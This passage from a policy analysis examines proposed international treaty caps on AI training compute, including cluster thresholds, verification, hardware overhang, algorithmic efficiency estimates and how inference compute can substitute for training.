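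The rule on clusters supports the limits on training. It covers any group of chips that exceeds sixteen Nvidia H100s in either arithmetic speed (measured in H100-equivalents) or memory. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their maximum speed with 8-bit numbers, they would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. The memory limit, 1,280 gigabytes, would cover some chips designed to stay under a limit on speed alone. Fourteen of the H20s that Nvidia made for China are only about as fast as two H100s, but they have 96 gigabytes of memory each, so together they would exceed the memory limit.

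The research rules go further than anything in the naval or nuclear treaties discussed so far. Even Gerard Smith's "Stop Where We Are" plan left laboratory research unrestricted. The coalition would ban or monitor research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay unrestricted. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they include these rules because a treaty that limits only compute or only algorithms would let capabilities grow through the other.

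The thresholds would be much easier to change than those in the naval treaties. The coalition would have a technical body that tests models trained under the agreement, partly to see whether the limits are still low enough. Its director could change a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. The drafters see the need for consensus as protection against pressure to relax the rules, but it also makes the rules hard to tighten. As algorithms improve, an unchanged threshold allows more capable models, so a deadlock would gradually weaken the limit.

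### What stays outside the count

The draft by Scher and colleagues deliberately exempts training runs below 10^22 FLOP. They think models of this size have so far been harmless, and they want to leave hobbyists alone. The draft does not limit the number of such runs, much as the Washington treaty limited the size of a cruiser but not how many a navy could build. A hundred runs of 10^22 FLOP add up to 10^24, but they produce a hundred small models, which are usually a poor substitute for one large one. The exemption therefore matters less than the missing limit on cruiser numbers did, as long as small models stay weak.

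Clusters of sixteen H100-equivalents or fewer could also remain outside monitored facilities. The drafters considered a lower threshold of eight, but they expect even sixteen to be difficult to enforce because small clusters are hard to find. The table below shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the training limit and when the drafters estimate authorities could register them.

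| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to perform 10^24 FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | never |

For most cluster sizes, registration would come shortly before the cluster could finish a prohibited run. This order of priorities is sensible, but it conflicts with the treaty text, which gives each country 120 days to find and declare every cluster above the threshold. The drafters estimate that countries would miss that deadline by more than a year for the smallest clusters. The estimates also depend on how much compute a dangerous model needs. If better algorithms cut that amount to a tenth, a cluster of 100 chips could train such a model in about twelve days, long before day 100.

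The technical body could authorize training above 10^24 FLOP for safety tests, self-driving cars, medical technology and "other activities deemed safe" by its director, unless the United States or China objected. The limit on training would depend partly on judgements about purpose, which are harder to check than a count of operations. In a talk about the proposal, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) acknowledged that it is hard to tell benign AI from dangerous AI.

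Some supporters of a cap have wanted to exempt a single multinational laboratory. The 2023 draft has no such exemption, and there is a good argument against one. If the cap is low enough to exceed safely, governments will want the same exemption for their own important projects. If exceeding it is dangerous, the danger remains when an international laboratory does it.

A military or intelligence agency may own more than sixteen H100-equivalents for work unrelated to AI, and it will not want foreign inspectors inside its classified facilities. The draft covers these sites but allows monitoring there to rely more on automation and less on physical access. Governments would therefore have the weakest evidence about some of the sites they most suspect. Scher and colleagues also worry that members might reject different rules for different sites as unfair.

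Compute in states that do not sign would go uncounted. The drafters estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Members would therefore normally refuse to sell non-members AI chips or the machines that make them. Non-members could still rent computers in member countries, where inspectors would check how those computers were used. For Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, the drafters suggest an arrangement like the one under which it accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

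The London Naval Treaty let members exceed its limits in response to an outsider, but the 2025 draft would not. Members could instead try to stop the outsider's training runs through sanctions, then cyber operations and, as a last resort, military attacks on data centres. The drafters accept the risk of such attacks because they believe that one superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone. A government that doubted this would have much less reason to attack another country's data centres, and without a credible threat the rule would not deter a determined outsider.

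### Wider coverage and more intrusive inspection

Training compute is easier to limit than data, algorithms or finished models because large runs need buildings full of chips and a great deal of electricity. Satellites can detect most data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, which have large power connections and give off a lot of heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find these without the owners' help.

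A lower threshold covers more work but requires more access. To find clusters of 1,000 chips, authorities would need sales records, interviews and visits to suspected sites. For clusters of sixteen, the draft relies more on informants and on monitoring the black market. Finding a cluster does not reveal what it is being used for, so the draft also provides for cameras, measurements of power use, declarations of each task and, at first, inspectors with continuing access to the chips. If the inspectors could not establish that the chips were being used legally, the owner would have to switch them off.

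Enforcing the research rules would require monitoring people, because an algorithm takes up no space and little electricity. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organizations. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom only hundreds are critical. Monitoring a few hundred people is feasible, though most democracies would be reluctant to do it. But the top AI conferences draw about 70,000 people, and millions have some technical knowledge of AI. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on a different kind of AI, which would be harder to notice than a large project.

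SALT I limited launchers, which satellites could count, but not warheads. The closest equivalent would be a compute treaty that counted only data centres visible from space. It would be relatively easy to agree on but would leave a great deal uncounted.

Some technical methods might reduce the need for inspectors. With 2025 methods, training a model requires faster links between chips than running it does, so a treaty could allow some clusters only slow links. Chips could also be built with counters that record their operations. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the mechanisms a treaty most needs are the least mature. It cites an estimate that counters would take between eighteen months and four years to develop, then another four years to reach enough chips. When operators cooperate, software can already recognize AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from a data centre's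 electricity use, network traffic and similar signs, but nobody has systematically tested such software against operators who try to disguise their activity.

The 2025 draft's procedure for inspecting undeclared sites is also weak. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours and could face up to twenty such inspections a year. But the coalition's Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and at first its only members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Both would still have inspectors at declared facilities and their own intelligence services, but the veto is a serious flaw in an agreement meant mainly to reassure these two countries about each other.

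### Hardware that accumulates under a cap

A cap on training runs does not have to limit the number of chips. Companies would still buy chips to run existing models, and the stock could keep growing while the cap lasted. When the cap ended, developers could use the whole stock for training. People who write about AI policy call this an overhang.

Suppose a country has enough chips for a training run of 10^26 FLOP when it signs, and its stock doubles every year. After five years it has enough for a run 32 times as large. Without the cap, its developers would have trained increasingly large models over those years, and everyone would have had some time to study each one. If the cap instead kept them at 10^24 FLOP and then no longer held, they could go to more than 3 × 10^27 in a single step. The jump might be smaller, because engineers would have lost practice with large runs and would probably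 start with some of intermediate size.

Most of this accumulation would happen without a cap, since companies want chips for running models. A cap might even slow it by removing demand for training chips. The main objection to a cap on training alone is therefore that the restraint can be reversed quickly. Japan reversed a limit in a similar way when it refitted its Mogami cruisers with 8-inch guns, but each ship had to go into a dockyard first. A data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents could exceed the draft's training limit in three hours, and in 100 days it could perform more than 800 times as many operations as the limit allows.

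The naval treaties damaged Britain's battleship yards, which made it harder to resume building. A halt to chip production would have a similar effect, since AI chips typically last only a few years. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments dismantled existing chips and the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They rejected this option because people would lose the use of existing AI, and because they think governments can track chips and monitor how they are used.

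Their draft deals with accumulation less drastically. The Executive Council may choose to limit annual chip production to prevent stockpiling, and the research rules restrict work on more efficient chips. A member that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice, compared with six in the 2023 draft. During that time it would have to destroy its large clusters and chipmaking equipment or hand them over to the coalition.

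A great power that left the treaty would be unlikely to give up its computers, since a state may leave only if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The drafters recognize the problem and mention North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They discuss chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing a licence, and switches that would let the United States and China disable each other's clusters. These would be more effective than a promise, but the draft treaty does not include them.

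Much also depends on how the cap ends. If one country withdraws suddenly, the others have a strong reason to use their chips at once. If all of them agree that the danger has passed, they can raise the threshold in steps and avoid most of the jump. The drafters suggest ending the restrictions only after researchers have shown for years that they can make AI systems reliably do what people intend. An agreed end is much less worrying, but a treaty has to allow for both.

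### Can a treaty count a general-purpose technology?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that the whole approach is a category error. Arms control counts weapons and caps their number, they say, but AI is a general-purpose capability. The same model can draft a legal brief, write a fraudulent email and help design a protein, and an inspector would see no change in the inventory. Countries compete over computing power, factories, skilled people and electricity, none of which they think a treaty can inspect or cap. (The authors disclose that an AI model, Claude 4.7, largely wrote the section with this argument, using ideas from a conversation with one of them.)

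Scher and colleagues wrote eight months earlier, so they were not replying directly, but their case addresses the main point. They propose counting chips instead of counting AI models or sorting them into civilian and military ones. Chips are physical, expensive and specialized, and developers need thousands of them for the most advanced models. Nvidia designs most AI chips, one Taiwanese company makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. A limit on training also applies whatever the model is for, so an inspector does not have to decide whether it will write briefs or fraudulent emails.

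The drafters have the better argument on this point. Dodge and Hochberg want strict export controls on chips, including those already sold, which would be pointless if nobody could track the chips. But export controls mainly require a government to supervise its own sellers, while a treaty requires it to know what a rival keeps on its territory. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. That 900,000-chip range is very large for a treaty meant to register clusters as small as seventeen chips.

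The objection is more persuasive as a point about what countries give up. A battleship had hardly any civilian use, so a navy that gave one up saved money. A country that accepts a compute cap gives up models that could be useful in medicine, business and science as well as in war, so it has more reason to ask for exemptions or stay out. The Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests that control is still possible, since inspectors monitor more than 700 nuclear facilities, many of them civilian. But Dodge and Hochberg point out that some of the technology and trained staff that countries shared for peaceful purposes from the 1950s onward ended up in weapons programmes.

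They also object that China would sign any treaty to slow the United States down and then cheat, while American courts enforced the rules at home. The drafters also assume that the two countries will distrust each other, so each would have its own inspectors and receive all the technical body's information. Whether that would be enough depends on how much access each country would grant, and the veto over inspections of undeclared sites would make it easier to refuse.

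### Where governments stand

No government appears to have proposed an international compute cap. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* described such international proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation.

The European Union's AI Act contains the nearest rule in force. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk. The Act does not ban such models, but their developers must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A US executive order of October 2023 also required developers to report large training runs, but the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. Both relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical means of checking them.

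Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, report that AI appeared on agendas inside and outside the United Nations in 2025, and that talks on autonomous weapons expanded from Geneva to New York. Those talks are about how armed forces use AI, so they could succeed without limiting anyone's training compute. China published a global action plan in 2025 that called for international cooperation on AI development and regulation. Dodge and Hochberg see such proposals as an attempt to hold the United States back.

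Scher and colleagues sketch a gradual path to their agreement, beginning with a joint American and Chinese declaration on responsible AI. The two countries would then exchange confidential information every year about their most important systems and data centres, and warn each other before large training runs. Only then would they negotiate the ban on training above 10^24 FLOP and test ways of verifying it.

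## Caps on training compute and more efficient algorithms

The 2025 treaty's drafters and critics of compute caps agree that better algorithms would weaken a limit that counts only operations. Arguments about this often conflate two claims. The first, continuation, is that algorithms improve anyway, so a fixed number of operations produces a better model every year. There is good evidence for this, although estimates of the speed differ widely. The second, redirection, is mostly conjecture. It is that developers who cannot train larger models would work harder on efficiency, so the cap itself would speed up algorithmic progress.

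### How quickly a fixed cap loses force

Algorithmic efficiency triples in a year if the training compute needed for a given level of performance falls to a third. Researchers multiply efficiency by the number of operations to get effective compute, so a developer with a hundredth of the operations can catch up once its methods are a hundred times as efficient. This is the case in the two-weapon model where r tends to 0.

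Suppose a treaty limits every training run to 10^24 FLOP, as the 2025 draft would, and the best existing models took 10^26. If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, a capped run can match those models after log(100)/log(g) years.

Estimates of g range widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) puts it at about 3. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 Epoch AI essay by Anson Ho, reports a figure of 6 from a December 2025 paper he co-wrote. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16 or 60, depending on how one averages the results.

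| Growth in efficiency per year | Source | Years until 10^24 FLOP matches 10^26 | Years until 10^22 FLOP matches 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | Ho and colleagues | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6x | Epoch AI | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 16x | MIRI, median | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 60x | MIRI, weighted mean | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The last column matters because the 2025 draft lets anyone train below 10^22 FLOP without permission.

Ho and colleagues studied only pretraining, the main training run, in language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated how much less data and how much smaller a model developers needed over time for the same performance, assuming that the saving grew at a constant rate. According to Epoch AI, a recalculation with newer data gives a 95 per cent range of 1.5x to 64x a year for the efficiency gain, so a capped run could need from one to eleven years to catch up. Ho also concedes that they assumed all companies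 had equally good methods at any given date, which is clearly false and could make the estimate much too high.

The 6x figure comes from the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The estimate varied from 2x to 50x between families of models, and two other methods in the paper gave 10x and 20x. Ho guesses that the rate across all stages of training is 10x a year, with an 80 per cent chance that it lies between 2x and 50x.

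*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, lists two more figures near the low end: a guess of 4x by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and an estimate of 3x from the falling prices of open models. Both agree with the figure from Ho and colleagues, but the three measure different things, so they support each other less than they seem to.

MIRI's figures describe how fast the training compute needed to match earlier models falls. Scher, who also worked on the treaty draft, compared models released between 2023 and 2025 on an index of ten benchmarks. For each level of performance, he found the successive models that reached it with record-low training compute and measured how fast the record fell. The rates ranged from 2x a year at one level to 30,000x at another, each based on at most eight models. The median was 16x a year, and a mean weighted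 by his own judgement was about 60x.

A commenter on the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* suspected that these high rates came from two models with unusually inefficient training, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Scher repeated the analysis without them. The mean fell to 44x, the median stayed at 16x, and the commenter withdrew the claim. It is harder to answer the objections that developers may have tuned later models to the benchmarks, and that models that reason at length shift part of their compute from training to use.

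Catching up with an existing model is also easier than surpassing it, because a developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one, a method called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of a larger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of its training compute. The usual way of counting leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. The faster rates may therefore be a fair guide to how soon a capped run could match models that exist when a treaty begins, but not to progress after that, because nobody would be training larger models to copy.

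The table compares a capped run with a fixed target, but without a cap, training runs would keep growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If it kept growing fourfold a year, then after 4.2 years an uncapped developer could use the same improved algorithms in a run 33,000 times as large as the cap allows. The cap would therefore do well on the third test, total capability. That may be enough for a government that wants to slow progress, but if the aim is to prevent a particular capability, a fixed cap only delays it.

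To keep a capability out of reach, the threshold would have to fall as fast as algorithmic efficiency rises. If efficiency triples every year, the threshold would have to drop in 4.2 years from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP, an amount within reach of a small cluster. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP has no formula for automatic adjustment, and cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26. Raising it makes sense for a rule meant to single out the largest models, but a cap meant to hold capability in place would have to fall.

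### Rates measured while compute was growing

All these rates come from years when developers were also using more and more compute, and part of the measured gain may depend on that growth. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training small LSTMs, an older type of language model that reads text one piece at a time, and small transformers, the type introduced in 2017 that underlies nearly all current language models. They also removed newer features from the transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same score.

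At small scale, all the changes tested together made training only 7.9 times as efficient as with the LSTM. Adding rough estimates from other studies for better data, better ways of splitting up text and mixture-of-experts designs brought the total to about 76. Ho and colleagues had estimated a gain of 22,000 times over the same period.

Much of the difference disappears if some improvements are worth more in larger runs. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the scale of leading models in 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, and got a total gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of that gain came from the transformer and Chinchilla scaling, a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Most of the other improvements gave about the same modest saving at any scale.

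Research summarized by Cunningham and colleagues concludes that limits on compute, including legal ones, may slow algorithmic progress substantially. They give the growth in algorithmic efficiency as 1.5x a year at small scale and 2.5x at the frontier. A training run of 10^24 FLOP would take 11.4 years to match one of 10^26 FLOP at the slower rate, and 5.0 years at the faster rate.

This is a good reason to doubt that the faster rates would continue under a cap, but the numbers are uncertain. The LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extends the trend by about five orders of magnitude. The experiments also left out training data, which may be the main source of recent progress. Epoch AI points out that models improved during the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. A cap on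 operations would not stop developers from improving their data.

A cap of 10^24 FLOP is also high, at about 75 times the 2023 scale that Gundlach and colleagues used. Developers at the cap would keep the transformer's full advantage for runs of that size and lose only any further advantage that larger runs might have added.

### Finding new methods under a cap

A cap could also slow progress by making better methods harder to discover. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, examined 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3. For each one, he added up the operations used to train every model in the experiments of the paper that introduced it, and recorded the speed of the hardware. He then counted how many of the innovations could have been developed under various caps.

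About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model, and about half would have been possible on eight H100s. Nine needed hardly any operations, in most cases because they perform the same calculations more efficiently, which can be checked without training a whole model. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. For example, ZeRO, which stops chips from storing duplicate copies of the same data, was tested on a cluster as fast as 50 H100s. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

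The limit in the 2025 draft treaty, 10^24 FLOP, is much looser than the caps he tested. It would have blocked none of the 36 innovations on his list, since the one that used the most compute took 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP for all its experiments together. Twenty-four of them each took less than 10^22 FLOP, the amount the draft leaves unrestricted. Without its separate rules on research, the draft would have done little to stop work of this kind.

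That may change, because the experiments are getting larger. For innovations that needed significant compute, the number of operations used grew about 2.5x a year. If this continues, the median such innovation will need 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and Barnett thinks a cap at that level may slow progress.

The study could understate or overstate how much a cap would hinder research on algorithms. Barnett could count only published experiments, so he missed failed attempts and later tests at larger scale. But researchers under a cap could also use compute more carefully or run a small cluster for longer. By the treaty drafters' estimates, eight H100s could perform 10^23 FLOP in about five months. The hardware result is the less reliable of the two because Barnett had no hardware figure for 13 of the innovations, ten of which took more than 10^22 FLOP. He also left out proprietary models and everything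 that developers do after pretraining.

More seriously, Barnett counted innovations without weighing them, so a small adjustment counts as much as the transformer. The results of Gundlach and colleagues give rough weights for the two most important innovations, the transformer and Chinchilla scaling. The transformer paper used only 4 × 10^19 FLOP, well within a cap at GPT-2's level. The Chinchilla study used about 10^23 FLOP, which is over that cap but under a cap of 10^24. Weighing the innovations therefore does not overturn Barnett's conclusion for a limit as loose as the draft's. But a method that helps mainly in large runs can look unremarkable in a small experiment, so researchers under a tight cap might have passed over the transformer.

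### Whether a cap would speed up work on efficiency

None of this shows that a cap would make developers put more effort into algorithms. The best argument that it would is in an appendix by Cunningham and colleagues. They suggest that past progress may have favoured large runs because developers expected to keep scaling up and looked for methods that worked well at that scale. Under a long-lasting limit on compute, developers might instead look for methods that make better use of small runs, a response economists call directed technical change. Academic laboratories already look for such methods to some extent.

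The appendix also contains a formula that shows why this matters. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and T the training compute. In the usual formula, capability is A × T, so better algorithms can always make up for a cap. In an extreme alternative, capability is T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. Better algorithms then help only until A reaches T, so capability can never exceed T^2 while T is fixed. This resembles the two-weapon model with a low r, where no amount of the free weapon makes up for the missing one. The ceiling may not apply if developers can find methods designed for small runs, but nobody has tested whether they can.

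A cap on training compute could both weaken and strengthen the incentive to develop more efficient algorithms. Efficient methods save less money on small runs than on large ones, so limiting the size of runs would reduce the savings. But under a cap, better algorithms would be one of the few legal ways to train a more capable model, which would make them valuable to a company that had fallen behind a rival. DeepSeek changed some of its methods in response to the American chip controls, but there is no clear evidence from this case that algorithms improved faster overall.

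A cap on the size of runs would also free hardware for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. A cap on each run would not restrict most of these experiments, and companies could run more of them on chips they had meant to use for larger models. A cap on hardware would reduce experiments too.

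The damage from a hardware cap would depend on whether researchers can replace compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this with the same kind of formula as the two-weapon model, with research compute and staff as the inputs. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries in those years, and the companies used more of it per employee. From the size of that shift, they calculated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means researchers and compute replace each other easily.

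They then tried a second version, in which progress depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. These experiments needed more compute as models grew. This time the elasticity was about zero, so extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

In the two-weapon model, capping one input at 20 units and using 80 units of the other lowers output from 50 to 46 if the elasticity is 2.58, and to 20 if it is zero. We therefore cannot tell from the study whether a hardware cap would slow research slightly or severely. Its data are also weak, because Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company, in every year, used one unit of compute for research for every three it used for training. That is hard to reconcile with the estimate that experiments took 90 per cent.

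Their second version implies that a cap on run size could speed up research on algorithms, though they do not discuss this. The number of full-size experiments a company can perform is its research compute divided by the compute of its largest run. If a treaty cut the largest run from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP and left research compute alone, the company could perform a hundred times as many. If a shortage of such experiments is what holds research back, the cap would remove the shortage and algorithms for runs of the permitted size would improve faster, which would be redirection in the strict sense. A treaty could prevent this by also limiting hardware or experiments.

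Even a large effect of this kind would matter less than the uncertainty about the underlying rate. Suppose a cap raised efficiency growth from 3x to 5.2x a year, a 50% increase on a logarithmic scale. A run of 10^24 FLOP would then match one of 10^26 FLOP after 2.8 years instead of 4.2. The estimates in the table already range from 4.2 years to 1.1 without any redirection.

### AI systems that do research

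AI systems can now do part of the research on algorithms, which adds labour without adding staff. This could make up for a shortage of chips if labour easily replaces compute, but not if the elasticity of substitution between them is close to zero. In that case, Whitfill and Wu think runaway progress without more compute would be fairly implausible.

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether AI already helps research enough for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in compute or human staff. They calculated that this would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise research productivity by 15 per cent. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers said that its models made them about four times as productive, which comes to about 9 per cent for each of the 16 points the models had gained since February 2025. The fourfold figure is probably too high,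 so AI's real contribution is likely to be further below the threshold, though that contribution seems to be rising.

The threshold depends on how fast algorithms improve, which they assumed was 3x a year. If the rate is 10x, as Ho now guesses, and nothing else in the calculation changes, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and 9 per cent would be above it. But other inputs have probably changed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold again.

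Experiments by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, suggest that AI agents doing research run out of easy improvements quickly. METR had the agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per attempt. The returns to spending on human researchers fell much more slowly.

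Recent theory does not settle what a cap would do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI labour can replace human labour in research, but leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments. If AI systems doing research are good at finding better methods for small training runs, a cap of 10^24 FLOP could become ineffective within a year or two. If they need many experiments, a limit on hardware would slow them, but a limit on the size of each run would leave them most of the compute they use.

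## Caps on training compute and heavier use of inference

A developer barred from training a larger model can instead use more compute each time it runs its existing model. A cap on training runs does not limit this use of compute, called inference. Extra inference makes up for missing training well in some kinds of work and badly in others, so how much this gap matters depends on the task.

### How more compute improves an answer

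A language model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for every token it writes, so the simplest way to use more compute on a question is to have the model write more. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and it can check them and start again if they lead nowhere. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's chart of o1's scores on a difficult mathematics test. The scores rose with more reinforcement learning (training by trial and feedback) and with more compute per question after training.

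A model can also attempt the same problem many times and keep the best result. Suppose that a single attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, that attempts are independent, and that a program can check the answers. A hundred attempts then have a 63 per cent chance of including a correct one, and 500 attempts have a 99 per cent chance. This method depends on accurate checking. If the program accepts every correct answer but also 1 per cent of wrong ones, about half of the answers it accepts will be wrong, however many attempts the model makes.

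Several copies of a model can also work together. One might plan a project while others carry out parts of it or look for mistakes. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that software coordinating copies in this way, with tools and a lasting memory, can turn a model with modest abilities into a powerful agent.

Extra inference compute can bring very large gains in a game. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program from 2017, reached a rating of 5,185 when it searched through thousands of possible moves, according to Ord. Without search, it was rated 3,055, about the level of a human professional. By the usual rating formula, the version without search would beat the version with it about once in 200,000 games. But search suits Go much better than most work, because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner.

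### A worked example

A model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. A model with 10^11 active parameters therefore uses about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, leaving out the work of looking back over earlier text, which adds up in long answers. Writing a million tokens for a task takes about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, and 100 million such tasks take about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is twice a training cap of 10^25 FLOP, and a rule that counts only training compute would include none of it.

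The European Commission (2025) estimates in its guidelines for AI developers that training takes about six operations per parameter per token. At that rate, a model with about 100 billion parameters would reach a cap of 10^25 FLOP after training on about 17 trillion tokens. In this example, the model then generates 100 trillion tokens after training.

The total across 100 million separate answers measures how much work the model does, but those answers are not equivalent to one answer from a much larger model. For a treaty meant to keep a dangerous capability out of reach, the important quantity is how much a developer can gain by using a lot of inference on a single task.

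Ord reports that commercial frontier systems usually already use more compute in deployment than in training, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) repeats a reported ratio of about four to one.

### How far inference can replace training

Ord estimates that using ten times as much inference on a task improves performance about as much as using 3 to 10 times as much compute in pretraining. The gains often level off after inference has grown by a few orders of magnitude. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that in mathematics and coding, five or six orders of magnitude more inference can substitute for three or four orders of magnitude more training compute. At that rate, ten times as much inference is worth roughly four times as much training compute, which is within Ord's range. Their agreement is weaker evidence because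 Ord's figure comes from a 2023 Epoch AI study that Villalobos co-wrote. That study also predates the first reasoning models, so the gains may now level off only after larger increases in inference.

Suppose a treaty caps training at 10^24 FLOP and a developer wants to match a model trained with 10^26. Developers usually divide extra training compute evenly between a larger model and more data, so the capped model would have about a tenth of the parameters and need about a tenth of the compute to generate each token. The table shows what the developer would have to do to catch up on a given task.

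| Tenfold inference is worth | Tokens needed per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| 10x training compute | 100x | 10x |
| 5.6x training compute | 460x | 46x |
| 3x training compute | 16,000x | 1,600x |

The middle row uses the rate implied by Ord's example, in which a model trained with 10^24 FLOP performs like one trained with 10^27 after a 10,000-fold increase in inference. The last row may be out of reach, since returns often level off before then. In an earlier version of the report, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (March 2025), Ord doubted that a GPT-4-level model could make good use of most of a 100,000-fold increase. Developers are working to raise that limit, and OpenAI's o3 could already use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

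The cost matters much less to someone who needs only a few answers. A model with 10^11 parameters uses about 3 × 10^18 FLOP to write 16 million tokens, which would take one H100 about an hour at half its maximum speed with 8-bit numbers. An intelligence agency looking for a flaw in a rival's software could easily pay for thousands of such attempts, but a company serving 100 million customers could not increase its costs 1,600-fold. Ord similarly argues that heavy inference makes stealing a model less attractive to anyone who wants to run it at scale, but lets more models reach the level needed for a few dangerous tasks, such as finding information on biological weapons.

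A cap on training compute does more to limit what AI can do cheaply for everyone than what it can do once at great expense. It works best for tasks where nobody can check the answers reliably, because extra attempts help least with those tasks.

### Inference inside the training process

Ord distinguishes inference in deployment, when a finished model serves its users, from inference during training, when a developer runs a model to produce training data for the next one. The two have different consequences for governance.

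Heavier inference in deployment slows the spread of a new capability. If each task needs a hundred times as much inference, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks. The first systems to match human workers might cost more than the workers, in which case governments could study them before they had much effect on the economy. But deployment can be spread over many sites, while training benefits from having its chips in one place, so Ord expects a shift towards inference to weaken oversight based on watching large data centres.

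Inference during training may instead speed progress up. The developer gives a model a lot of compute to solve problems, keeps the best solutions, and trains a new model to produce them directly. AlphaGo Zero learned this way. It played 25,000 games against itself using search, trained on the results so that it could choose good moves with less searching, and repeated the process until it had played 29 million games. It had started with random moves, so its professional strength without search came entirely from this training.

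The developer then runs the extra inference only once, and every later user gets a better answer without additional tokens. In October 2025 Ord was unsure whether repeated rounds of this would work for language models and knew of no laboratory that had succeeded. If it does work, outsiders may not notice, because the EU's rules for the largest models require oversight only when a developer puts the model on the European market.

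This use of inference makes it hard to say where training ends. A chip does the same arithmetic whether the model's answer goes to a customer or into a training set, and a company could save answers from ordinary use and train on them months later.

Generating training text can take far more compute than training on it. Suppose a model with 10^11 parameters generates 10^13 tokens of training text for a smaller model with 10^10 parameters. Training the smaller model takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and generating the text takes 2 × 10^24. If the developer keeps only one sample in ten, generating enough text takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about 33 times as much as the training.

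### What existing thresholds count

The EU's AI Act deals with part of this problem. Its threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies to "cumulative" training compute, which, according to the preamble, includes compute used to generate synthetic data (text or other material that a model produces for training). Under the European Commission's guidelines, developers should count this compute if the data is not publicly accessible, even for samples they discard, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on ten should count the compute for all 100.

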